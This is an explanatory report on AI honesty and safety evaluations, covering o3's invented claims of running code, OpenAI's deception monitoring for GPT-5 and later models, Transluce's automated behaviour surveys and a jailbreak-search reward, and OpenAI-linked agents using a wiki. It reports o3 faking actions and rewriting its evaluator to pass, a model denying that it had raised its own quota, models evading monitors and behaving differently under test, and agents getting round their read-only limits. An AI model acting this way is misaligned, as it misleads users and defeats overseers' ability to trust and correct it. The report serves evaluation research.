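Calling a model's statement a lie requires evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic's research on lie detection offers a good working definition of lying, since it used models that generate statements they believe to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) was built to distinguish lying from inaccuracy, because many supposed tests of honesty only check whether a model's answers are correct. On its questions, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

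The clearest sign that o3 lied would be a chain of thought noting that no code had run, followed by a reply claiming that it had. Weaker evidence would come from asking o3, in a neutral conversation with the same set-up, whether it could run code. If it reliably answered no but still claimed to have run a program when challenged about a prime number, ignorance of its tools would poorly explain the false claim.

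With access to a model's weights, researchers could also look for signs of falsehood in its activations. Yin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell correct replies from invented tool use in their Qwen model. In the later layers, the classifiers were right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This signal is weak and may not represent a belief, since the activations might differ because the two kinds of reply contain different words.

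Confabulation seems the most likely explanation for o3's more elaborate stories, such as the clipboard error and the closed interpreter, because o3 was explaining earlier answers and no longer had access to the reasoning behind them. Its first claim to have run a program could be a simple mistake about which tools it had. But the visible conversations would look the same if o3 had been lying, and only OpenAI could examine the chains of thought that might settle the question.

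## How OpenAI, the press and researchers responded to the o3 report

OpenAI later searched its models' chains of thought for signs of deception and published the results with GPT-5 in August 2025. Until then, most discussion of Transluce's report took place in the press and online, where many readers learned of it as part of a wider story about o3 making things up.

### False facts and invented actions

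Two days after the report appeared, TechCrunch (2025) reported how often OpenAI's new models hallucinated. Its figures came from OpenAI's own results on PersonQA, the test of publicly available facts about people. o3 hallucinated on 33 per cent of the questions and o4-mini on 48 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for o1 and 14.8 per cent for o3-mini. Other outlets soon repeated the numbers, including Techzine in *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*.

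OpenAI's explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, was that o3 makes more claims overall. Suppose an older model answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 45 right and 15 wrong, while a newer one answers 95 and gets 62 right and 33 wrong. The newer model gives more correct answers, but also more than twice as many false ones. Zvi Mowshowitz was unimpressed by this defence in his review of the model, *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, because he thought o3 shouldn't be making the extra claims.

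The same defence would not work for the behaviour Transluce studied, because without a code tool, o3 could make more claims to have run code but all of them would be false.

TechCrunch treated the two findings as separate. It described Transluce's result as evidence that o3 tends to make up actions it took on the way to an answer, and gave the example of o3 claiming to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro. The example suited a general audience because the claim could not have been true. o3 could run Python in ChatGPT, so a claim that it had done a calculation might be true, but it had no way to run code on an outside laptop there.

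Futurism blurred the difference when it reported that o3 "had a strong tendency to hallucinate, especially when generating computer code". Readers could easily take this to mean that o3 writes faulty programs, which Transluce had not tested. Transluce may have contributed to the confusion by calling o3's inventions "hallucinated outputs" in its write-up. TechSpot turned to Neil Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, for a hypothesis about why the PersonQA results had got worse, although his team had studied a different problem.

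The difference matters to users because many people who doubt an answer will ask the model to check it instead of looking it up themselves. A model that invents actions may reply that it has checked when it hasn't, and the user will then trust the false answer more.

### What other people saw

Mowshowitz reproduced most of Transluce's announcement and commented that o3 was "essentially gaslighting the user at this point". He still expected to use o3 for most of his own work, because it was so good at searching the web and combining its tools.

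Some of the users he quoted had similar complaints. Srivatsan Sampath called o3 "insanely brilliant" about 75 per cent of the time but said it was lying the other 25 per cent, and he went back to Google's Gemini 2.5. He doesn't describe counting anything, so his percentages are an impression. Mena Fleischman wrote that o1 could never back down once it had made a mistake and that o3 was no better. This fits Transluce's finding that older reasoning models also invented actions, although a model can stick to a wrong answer without inventing any.

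Other people confirmed one small part of the report. Transluce had found a conversation in which o3 mentioned a "Yap score", which might have been another invention. Peter Wildeford and the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator both reported the same term in ChatGPT's hidden instructions to its models. Wildeford, looking at o4-mini, wrote that the score controlled the length of the answers. They too had probably obtained the text from a model, but separate conversations would be unlikely to produce the same odd name by chance.

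No independent group appears to have repeated Transluce's automated conversations on the released o3 and published the results. This may now be difficult, because OpenAI has marked its page for o3 and o4-mini as describing a system no longer in production. The users' stories support the claim that o3 invented actions in ordinary use, but they don't show whether Transluce's rates or its ranking of the five models were right.

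### Arguments over lying and misalignment

Soon after the report, Daniel Johnson, another of its authors, described a follow-up finding. He wrote that in the chain-of-thought summary OpenAI shows users, o3 planned to tell the truth, but then made something up anyway.

This finding weakens the explanation that o3 was merely mistaken about its tools. If o3 had planned to admit that it hadn't run any code, it had that information shortly before it wrote the false answer. But the finding doesn't establish that o3 lied on purpose, since a plan to tell the truth isn't a plan to deceive. The evidence is also limited because a summary leaves things out and Johnson gave no count of how often this happened.

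Forum commenters disagreed about what to call the behaviour. Some thought "lying" was the only honest word, since the reasoning summaries sometimes showed a model planning to mislead the user and then doing it. Others replied that a model can fail to use knowledge it has if the request doesn't prompt it to. For example, a model writing a small child's thoughts may make them far too sophisticated, then agree when asked that no child would think that way.

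The two views have different practical consequences. A model that deceives people in pursuit of some goal would probably do so wherever deception helps, including in situations its developer has never tested. If the model's honesty instead depends on which habits a situation brings out, the developer can make progress by finding the situations that lead to dishonesty and training the model on them.

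Commentators also connected the report with METR's tests of o3 as an agent. METR estimated that o3 tried to cheat in 1 to 2 per cent of its task attempts. In one attempt, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its work so that every submission would count as a success. In another, it copied the output of an existing solution and called this a "cheating route" in a code comment.

That comment is better evidence of awareness than anything in the prime-number conversation, where o3 never described its account as false. But METR caught o3 taking real actions to raise its score, whereas Transluce caught it describing actions it never took, so evidence of intent in one case isn't evidence of intent in the other. People probably discussed the two together because training that rewards only the final result could encourage both behaviors.

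Mowshowitz quoted David Zechowy's argument that there was an incentive to fix such behaviour because it made the models less useful. Mowshowitz agreed about the incentive but pointed out that it had not worked so far. He also worried that developers would apply patches that only hid the problem, teaching models to avoid detection. OpenAI's results for its next major model provide some evidence on both points.

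### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5

OpenAI had published one related case in o3's system card, where Apollo Research described o3 raising its computing quota and then denying it. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly in any detail to Transluce's finding in the weeks after the report.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, dated 7 August 2025, acknowledged that o3 "would sometimes make false claims about actions it had taken" and cited Transluce's report as the source. It discussed this behaviour under deception, separately from hallucination, and defined deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The definition does not require intent, so a model that was confused about its tools would also count as deceptive.

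To reduce the behaviour, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for reporting this. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the model didn't have. Other tasks required it to use a web browser that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors, or to answer questions about missing images. Shi, Zhao and Song had similarly rewarded small models for answering "I don't know" to unanswerable mathematics problems.

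OpenAI then compared the new model with o3. The first three rows of the table show the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, so lower is better. The last row shows the share of unanswerable or badly posed questions that the model recognised as such and declined to answer, so higher is better.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |
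| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

When someone asked o3 about a chart it could not see, it usually answered as though it could. This is close to what Transluce had found with code, and the behavior appeared without an investigator agent. OpenAI also divided the coding tasks by type of obstacle and found less deception in 10 of the 11 types.

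The three largest improvements are all in settings that OpenAI had used in training. A model could learn to say that an image is missing without becoming more honest about other things. AbstentionBench, which outside researchers had written, is probably the test least like the training, and there the gain was only nine percentage points. (It is also a less direct test of honesty, since a model may answer a bad question because it hasn't noticed the flaw.)

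How much factual accuracy improved depended on the test. On SimpleQA, without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly and 40 per cent wrongly, compared with 54 and 46 per cent for o3. On requests for longer answers, such as biographies, it made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. Neither result could have been predicted from the drop in deceptive answers, which is a good reason to measure factual errors and deception separately.

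None of the four tests quite matches Transluce's. A broken browser returns an error message that signals a failure, but o3 got no such signal in Transluce's conversations because it had no code tool to call. Transluce's conversations also included follow-up questions, which brought out many of o3's more elaborate stories. Someone would have to run that kind of conversation on GPT-5 to see whether it would still claim to have used a laptop.

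### Deception in ordinary use

Transluce could not measure how often o3 invented actions in ordinary use. OpenAI came closer, because it had the chains of thought and a large set of conversations representative of real use. An AI monitor read them and flagged about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 2.1 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's. Given o3's rate, it isn't surprising that people were sharing examples within days of o3's release.

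These rates cover many kinds of deception, some of them minor, so the rate for invented actions alone must be lower. For instance, in the one category where gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3, it did not cite sources although its instructions required them. OpenAI noted that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite.

The monitor makes mistakes, and OpenAI measured them on a separate set of conversations. Of the responses that the monitor flagged, 81 per cent really were deceptive, and it caught 84 per cent of all the deceptive ones. If both figures also hold for o3's real conversations, its true rate was

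$$4.8\% \times \frac{0.81}{0.84} \approx 4.6\%,$$

and the monitor wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of its honest responses.

Now suppose that the monitor was equally likely to flag an honest response from gpt-5-thinking. False alarms would then make up nearly half of that model's 2.1 per cent. Allowing for these false alarms and for the 16 per cent of deceptive responses that the monitor misses, with the same correction as for Transluce's grader, gives a true rate of

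$$\frac{0.021 - 0.0096}{1 - 0.16 - 0.0096} \approx 1.4\%.$$

On these assumptions, deception fell by about 70 per cent, more than the 56 per cent fall in the raw figures.

The lower rate is unlikely to be entirely the result of gpt-5-thinking revealing less in its chain of thought, though that might explain part of it. Mowshowitz had worried about patches that hide the problem in this way. In April 2026, OpenAI added measurements of how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Averaged across the test environments, monitors did better with gpt-5-thinking than with o3.

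OpenAI's figures for factual errors in ChatGPT are easy to confuse with these. OpenAI's chart for the same system card shows that, with web browsing on, 22.0 per cent of o3's responses contained at least one major factual error, compared with 4.8 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's. The figure of 4.8 per cent appears in both sets of results by coincidence.

Apollo Research provided an outside check in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*. GPT-5 acted deceptively about half as often as the comparison model, averaged over 24 test environments. But in 14 per cent of samples GPT-5 showed awareness that someone was testing its alignment, and Apollo could not rule out that it behaves better in tests than elsewhere. OpenAI's monitoring of representative conversations is less open to this objection, but outsiders can't repeat that monitoring.

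### Whether the report caused the change

OpenAI changed its training and tests after Transluce published its report, and cited the report when explaining the problem. OpenAI did not say that the report had prompted the changes, and no public evidence shows that it had.

OpenAI had several other reasons to act. Apollo and METR had told it about related behaviour before o3's release, and customers were complaining in public. The month before Transluce's report, OpenAI researchers had published work on catching misbehaviour by monitoring chains of thought. They later used this method to measure deception in real conversations.

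The choice of tests also points to other influences. OpenAI wrote that it had picked settings where earlier reasoning models had shown "particularly pronounced problems with deception", namely broken browsers, missing images and impossible coding tasks. If Transluce's report had been the main inspiration, at least one test would probably have had a user ask for a calculation when the model couldn't run code. The citation shows that OpenAI accepted the finding as evidence about o3, and the report may have added to the pressure to do something, but GPT-5 might well have had the same training without it.

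### Later models

OpenAI kept testing for deception. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 that December, has separate sections on hallucinations and deception.

By March 2026, OpenAI was also estimating rates of deception before releasing a model. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took conversations representative of recent use of GPT-5.2, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. An automatic system then labelled the new replies using the categories of deception from the GPT-5 card. OpenAI used the results mainly to detect when a model had become much worse.

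It also added a category called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it had found in GPT-5.1. The name suggests that the model really does use a tool, but for a misleading reason, whereas o3 claimed to have used tools when it had not. Anyone checking a log of tool calls would quickly spot o3's false claims, but would see nothing wrong with a real calculator call.

Rewriting only the last reply has a drawback for studying invented actions. If the user asks how the model got an earlier answer, that answer came from GPT-5.2, so the test doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would explain its own answer. o3's story about the clipboard developed over several replies, each building on the one before.

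OpenAI's main results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cover a broader class of behaviour than false claims about actions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but it can't be converted into a rate of false claims or compared with the figures for o3. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to add that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

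In OpenAI's direct comparison with o3, which is more than a year old, the behaviour was much less common in GPT-5 but had not disappeared. None of the figures above measures how often a current model claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. Transluce's method could be used to find out, and it needs only an investigator agent and access to the new model without a code tool.

A test like Transluce's may also become more useful because it doesn't depend on reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

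## Automated surveys of behaviour across many models

Transluce knew what to look for in o3 because testers had already noticed the model claiming to have run code. In a survey, investigators instead search for many behaviours at once, or put the same situations to many models, and count the results. One conversation can prove that a model is capable of something, but a survey also lets investigators estimate how often the behaviour appears under the same conditions and check whether other companies' models share it and whether a newer version has improved.

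Transluce published three surveys in the summer of 2026.

| Survey | Models | Material | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdChat | 6 models with open weights | More than 175,000 transcripts | An AI judge that works through yes/no questions |
| User awareness | 24 models, mainly two versions of Claude Sonnet | About 34,400 replies to borderline requests alone | Numbers that the models state, plus an AI judge for one task |
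| Mental health | 77 variants from eight developers | More than 50,000 conversations | AI judges for 14 behaviours |

### Behaviours that ordinary testing misses

If a model produces a harmful reply once in a million times, a test of 10,000 replies has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, but a service that generates a billion replies will produce it about a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such cases from small tests. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour, and used the largest observed values to forecast what would happen over far more prompts.

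In June 2025, Transluce published *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, a study of how to find prompts that are likely to bring out a specified behaviour. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts of this kind. The targets were Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek models.

If such an agent were rewarded only when the target showed the behaviour, and that happened once in 10,000 replies, almost every prompt it tried would receive no reward, and a slightly better prompt would usually score the same as a useless one. Transluce therefore used a reward called the propensity bound, or PRBO. It requires a second source of replies, the proposal, which shows the behaviour much more often than the target does. The proposal could be a copy of the target with an extra instruction to misbehave.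 It generates a reply, and the software calculates how likely the target would have been to write exactly the same text.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which uses the same method, gives the reward as

$$R = \lambda S + \log \frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the agent's prompt and $y$ is the proposal's reply. $S$ is a grader's score for how well the reply fits the description of the behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. $p_M$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the target and the proposal give to the reply. The agent can raise its reward by finding prompts that make the bad reply more likely, even if the target has never written it.

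The software calculates $p_M(y \mid x)$ by multiplying the probabilities that the target model assigns to each token of the reply. This is much easier with open weights, because a chat service normally returns only the text its model generates. Transluce therefore needed open models for a study of written replies.

The average reward is a lower bound because

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_M}\!\left[e^{\lambda S}\right] \;\ge\; \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p_M}{q}\,e^{\lambda S}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\lambda S + \log p_M - \log q\right].$$

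The left side averages over the target's own replies, and it grows when the behaviour becomes more common or more pronounced. The middle expression averages over the proposal's replies and corrects for how much more often the proposal produces them than the target does. It can be smaller than the left side only if the proposal never produces some replies. The last step holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality).

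For a simple case, let the score be zero when a reply shows the behaviour and very negative when it doesn't. The left side is then the logarithm of the behaviour's probability. Suppose only two of the target's possible replies to a prompt show the behaviour. The target writes reply A with probability 0.3 per cent and reply B with probability 0.1 per cent, so the true rate is 0.4 per cent. Somebody who sampled 100 replies would have a 67 per cent chance of seeing neither.

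A proposal that writes A and B equally often gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.003}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.001}{0.5} \approx -5.67,$$

and $e^{-5.67}$ is about 0.35 per cent, slightly below the true rate. If the proposal wrote A three times as often as B, as the target does, the bound would be exactly 0.4 per cent. If it never wrote B, the bound would fall to 0.3 per cent.

The guarantee covers only the average. In the example, a single draw of A from the first proposal gives 0.003/0.5, or 0.6 per cent, which is too high. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to avoid this sampling error by collecting different harmful replies and adding up the exact probabilities that the model gives them. Finding A would prove a rate of at least 0.3 per cent, and finding B as well would raise that to 0.4 per cent, however the search was done. Both methods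 still depend on correctly identifying which replies are harmful. Both also concern one prompt at a time, so a high bound does not mean that many users will encounter the behaviour. A low bound may just mean that the proposal missed most of the bad replies.

In September 2025, Transluce also published a report on how well the safeguards of frontier models withstand investigator agents.

### WeirdChat, a catalogue of strange replies

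People who get an odd reply from a language model usually share a screenshot. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a list on LessWrong, collects such cases, including a tendency to mention goblins and gremlins in OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. Its author hoped to turn the list into a repeatable test but didn't have time. They also struggled to work out which version of GPT-4o had been the most sycophantic, or eager to please, because OpenAI had changed the model several times without changing its name.

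WeirdChat avoids both problems. Its entries include the prompts, and the models have open weights, so anyone can send the same prompt to the same version of a model. Chowdhury and colleagues searched DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two Qwen3.6 models for behaviours that a single message could trigger. These included harm to users, illegal advice, misinformation and false accounts of the model's own actions, which would include o3's claim to have used a laptop. One search method used the model's internals to evolve a prompt towards the behaviour, and the other generated and tested prompts in bulk.

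Transluce found more than 1,300 patterns, each a group of similar prompts that bring out the same behaviour, with an average of about 135 transcripts per pattern. Some are comic, as when a user asked Inkling how to clean grout and received cleaning advice followed by a sexual proposition. Others would be dangerous in real use. Nemotron 3 Ultra responded to a request for a friendship ritual with instructions for self-injury. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user whose medical bills were exhausting his family's savings that he should end his life, though later in the same reply it gave him a crisis line number and told him not to act on such thoughts.

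Chowdhury and colleagues estimated how often each pattern occurs by having the model answer many more times. This step is necessary because an automated search also picks out prompts that produced a behaviour by chance. If 1,000 prompts each have a 1 per cent chance of producing a behaviour, trying each once will give about ten successes, and those ten prompts will seem to produce it every time unless they are tried again. In the new replies, some behaviours appeared 1 per cent of the time and others consistently. The total of 1,300 therefore includes both rare and consistent faults, and does not measure how bad the six models are.

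The judge was Gemma 4 31B, which used a rubric of yes/no questions for each behaviour. An early version of the self-harm rubric counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts is good at finding such errors, because a prompt that the judge wrongly counts as a success scores as high as one that really works. People therefore labelled transcripts from the search, and an AI system rewrote the rubric until the judge's answers consistently matched the labels.

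Gemma was also one of the six models under study, which is a weakness. If it doesn't recognise something as misinformation, it may both write it and pass it when judging. The rubrics' narrow questions should reduce this risk, but a better check would be for another company's model to regrade a sample of Gemma's transcripts, all of which are public.

The catalogue is also useful for finding unexplained behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat. The question had nothing to do with Russia, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why the model switched languages. Anthropic had a similar problem with an early version of one of its models. According to Infobae's *Una IA que aprendió a hacer trampa* (2026), the company traced it to training data that paired questions translated into English with answers in their original language.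 The same fault might explain DeepSeek's reply. If so, the model should also answer English questions in other languages, mostly when the questions read like translations. Outsiders could test this without seeing the training data.

### Whether the user's name changes the answer

WeirdChat's prompts don't identify the user, but real assistants often have information about the user. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model the email address of the user's account. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this information changes how a model behaves on tasks where the user's identity should be irrelevant.

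They simulated 280 users in four groups of 70, and supplied each one's email address, name and occupation through Claude Code. One group used the identities of well-known people in AI, chosen with a focus on safety researchers. A second group paired each of these people with an invented name at the same employer, to separate the effect of the name from that of the employer. The other two groups were celebrities from outside AI and invented members of the American public, who served as the baseline.

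Claude then faced about 100 items in each of four tasks. It chose an action in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, rated other replies out of ten, and responded to requests that might be harmful. Only the last task needed an AI judge, and the judge didn't see the user's identity, so the name could not directly influence its scores.

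When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI rather than a member of the public, Claude's confidence in its own actions was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimate of its chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its marks were 0.11 points lower. These average differences are tiny, but some individuals had a much larger effect, especially Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude's confidence fell by 5.0 points when she appeared to be the user. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect, when about one would be expected by chance.

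Claude refused borderline requests from well-known AI people about as often as those from anyone else, but it was 7.3 points less likely to show suspicion towards Askell and 14 points more likely to show it towards the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues stress that these differences reflect what the model learned about a name and imply nothing about the person.

Some of these differences are more certain than others. Zhong and colleagues estimate that chance alone typically moves a user's average by 0.45 points on the confidence task and by 2.77 points for suspicion. A fall of 5.0 points on the confidence task is therefore far larger than chance would typically produce. Claude was 11 points less suspicious of Askell under her published email address but only 3.3 points less under one that the team constructed, a gap of 7.7 points. Chance typically moves the difference between two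 such averages by 2.77 × √2, or 3.9 points, so this gap is only about twice the typical variation. With so many people and measures, some gaps of that size will occur by chance.

The team repeated two of the tasks, the dilemmas and the marking, on 24 models from six families, using Askell and four controls. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of the 24 models. The drop was statistically significant in 16 after correction for the number of tests, and no model showed a significant rise. The effect is therefore not limited to Claude, but the names that produce it seem to vary by model. In a full run on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, Askell ranked 45th. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, ranked first, and an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranked second.

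Models rarely mentioned the user in their reasoning. In the main runs, a judge found explicit references to the user's identity in 0.84 per cent of the reasoning traces it read, and to being in a test in 1.5 per cent. Anthropic shows only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, which may omit some references. But newer models from several families also mention the user's identity or a test less than older ones did, while the shifts in behaviour remain. Other research suggests that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into text during 16 evaluations. In ten of them, signs that the model recognised a test appeared more than 5 per cent of the time. In most of the evaluations, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned being in a test.

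Zhong and colleagues first tried more tasks in a small pilot and scaled up only those where identity appeared to matter. Several others showed no effect, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts contained cheating. The main runs used new data, so the measured shifts are a fair estimate for the tasks in the study, but not of how common such shifts are across everything a model does. Two of the tasks record Claude's predictions about itself, and a model that reports less confidence to a safety researcher may still act the same way.

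The finding still poses a problem for safety testing, because many tests use invented names and companies. If a model behaves differently with certain real people, these tests will miss it.

### Simulated users in a mental health crisis

For its evaluation of 31 August 2026, Transluce wrote profiles of 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and had an AI system play them, because testing the models on real people would have been unethical. The simulated users held conversations of about 20 messages with models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Each of the 77 model variants took part in roughly 650 conversations. Transluce used the same profiles for every model, so differences between models could not be due to some getting harder cases.

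More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours and check how the judges scored them. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The others are more exploratory, such as writing fiction about suicide when the details suggest the story is about the user.

The newer models did much better in obvious crises. They almost never endorsed suicide, and they directed users to human help more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for instance by helping to write a farewell note. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, the Chinese models did worse overall and rarely sent users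 to other people for support.

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London had reached a partly similar result in April. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that they had five models talk to one simulated user, "Lee", whose delusions grew over 116 turns. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the danger. GPT-4o went along with Lee's beliefs, as did the much newer Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models are not necessarily safer.

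In response, Google told reporters that it takes a research-based approach to providing information and crisis contacts in Gemini, according to РБК-Україна's *Провал захисту ШІ*, a Ukrainian article based on reporting by Axios. OpenAI noted "positive progress" and promised to keep working with researchers. Anthropic emphasised the value of such analysis for its classifiers, which detect users in crisis during a conversation. None of the three companies appears to have disputed the figures, but all had cooperated with the evaluation by giving Transluce special access to compare their chatbot apps with their APIs, the interfaces developers use to send text to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymised information about real conversations.

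Most testers use the API because it is easy to automate, whereas most people use the app, where the company may add instructions and filters. Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners displaying crisis resources. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an earlier audit of ChatGPT, found large differences between the app and the API and concluded that API tests alone were not enough. Both findings can be true, since an app can be better on some behaviours and worse on others without being safer overall. Researchers can no longer make the comparison for GPT-4o and its contemporaries, because their developers have removed them from the apps. Transluce's figures for those models therefore describe the API, and people who used them in the apps in 2024 and 2025 may have had a different experience.

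### From simulated rates to ordinary use

Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases, so the rates it found, like the elicited rates for o3, may be well above those in ordinary use. A rate of 36 per cent in the simulation therefore doesn't mean that a model reinforces the delusions of 36 per cent of the people who have them.

When it investigated o3, Transluce had no data on what users asked for. This time it released MHUsage, a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which others could use to weight the simulated conversations by how common each kind is. The result would still depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. The British government's AI Security Institute compared questions written by people with machine-generated ones and found the human questions far more varied. It warned that tests built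 on synthetic questions probably misjudge how models behave in real use.

Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, used the slower method of having people write the messages. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 dialogues to test 25 models. In about 35 per cent of cases, the models recognised distress but offered no useful resource such as a hotline. This is less encouraging than Transluce's account, but both may be right, because newer models can refer people to help more often than their predecessors and still fail to do so a third of the time.

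The AI judges add their own errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would produce six or seven false cases for each model in Transluce's evaluation. Transluce found almost no cases of newer models endorsing suicide, so its judge for that behaviour must rarely flag harmless conversations. But a judge that missed subtle endorsements would also find almost no cases. To check for missed cases, clinicians would have to read a random sample of the conversations that the judge did not flag. Transluce has published the transcripts and more than a million judgments needed for this check.

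Surveys also use different cut-offs. Anthropic used a tool called Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including "delusional sycophancy", and counted a conversation if the judge scored it at least 7 out of 10. Transluce had required 4 out of 5 in its tests of o3. Even if two surveys use the same name for a behaviour, their percentages aren't comparable unless they share the rubric and the cut-off. Separate scores for separate behaviours also matter, because a model can give a hotline number and help with a farewell note in the same reply, and a single safety score would hide one or the other.

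### A lower score that came from a time limit

Terminal-Bench doesn't need an AI judge to score runs, since each one either completes the task or doesn't, but comparing scores can still mislead. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.1 Codex solved 36.9 per cent of the tasks, while its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, solved 43.4 per cent. When Transluce ran the benchmark in early 2026, the newer model trailed by 11.4 percentage points. From these scores alone, a buyer would conclude that OpenAI had made its programming model worse.

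Transluce paired each failed run with a successful run by the other model on the same task and had a language model explain the failure. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file while writing to it. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time while training a model, installing large packages or cracking a password. Transluce then counted the timeouts directly, so this part of the finding doesn't depend on the language model's explanations. GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49 per cent of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29 per cent. The benchmark's instructions never mention a time limit, so neither model had any reason to prefer a faster method.

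On the tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points. Transluce concluded that the model's lower overall score probably came from timeouts rather than weaker ability. The transcripts are good evidence that timeouts lowered the score, but the 7-point lead is weaker evidence than it looks that the model is no less able, because Transluce chose those tasks by how the runs had ended.

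The problem shows up in a hypothetical case where a hasty model and a patient one each solve 50 of 100 tasks, with no connection between which tasks they solve. The hasty model submits a wrong answer to every task it can't do. The patient one keeps trying, so it times out on 40 of its failures and submits a wrong answer to only 10. Removing the tasks with timeouts leaves 60, of which the patient model solved 50 and the hasty one about 30. The patient model then appears to be 33 points ahead, although the two are equally good. Real models tend to find the same tasks hard, which would make the bias smaller, but it could easily account for a lead of 7 points. Choosing data by a result and then measuring that result on it is called circular analysis. *Propensity Inference*, a study by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues of what makes models misbehave, took explicit measures against it.

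The totals don't settle the matter either. GPT-5.1 Codex had 20 percentage points more timeouts, so to close the 11.4-point gap, at least 57 per cent of those extra runs would have had to succeed with more time, and a higher share if GPT-5 Codex also gained from the extension. That is possible, but testing it would require running both models again with a longer limit. Another run with the original limit stated in the instructions would show whether GPT-5.1 Codex can work faster when told how long it has.

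## Public web records of AI agents linked to OpenAI

For two reports in September 2026, Cable and colleagues studied what AI agents had already done on the real internet, unlike Transluce's surveys, for which Transluce wrote the prompts and invented the users. The agents were trying to look up ordinary facts, such as school statistics and old divorce records. When a website blocked them, some tried to reach the data through other public services, and a few tried to break in. Outsiders could trace the requests months later through those services' public records.

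### The wiki where agents shared answers

Other investigators had found some of these agents first. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The posts were on an old German-language wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The investigators' best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed task of finding information on the web and meant them only to read pages. The agents found a way to write to the wiki anyway, and used it to ask each other for answers, pool results and trade ways around their restrictions.

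The activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI's employees found out about it, probably because the company stepped in. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. Outsiders could then compare other suspicious traffic with a known OpenAI swarm, the investigators' word for a large group of cooperating agents.

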